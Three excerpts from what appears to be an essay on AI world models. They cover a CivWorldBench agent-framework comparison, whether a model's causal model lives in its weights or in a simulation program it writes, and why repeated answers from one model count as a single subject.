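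Chen and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they switched the model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash to a different agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools. Its score for completing events went from 0.744 to 0.747, and its score for relations from 0.580 to 0.584. They conclude that the gaps they measured reflect the models and not the software. The two results are compatible, because the new framework gave the model no more information about the world, while Sol's manual described the rules of the game.

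Salay's formula for Sally suggests giving the credit to Sol and its manual together, not to Sol alone. That seems a fair description of who can do what, but it leaves open where the world model is. In another CivWorldBench test, models wrote a program to simulate the game, and the experimenters ran it with 50 random seeds. Sol's predictions of the effects of edits improved most with this method. The program was a causal model, since it could calculate what an edit would change, but it ran on a computer outside the network. Sol's weights had to contain enough information to write the program, but the network did not have to be able to run the simulation itself. Similarly, a physicist can write the equations for an orbit without being able to picture where the planet will be in three weeks.

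Copying also affects what counts as a large sample. Povinelli tested seven chimpanzees, so a finding that held for all of them was some evidence about chimpanzees in general. Yildirim and Paul's ten answers about the sphere and the cube all came from one set of weights, so they are ten trials with a single subject. A thousand more would show very precisely how GPT-4 answers that question, but not whether another network trained the same way would answer similarly.
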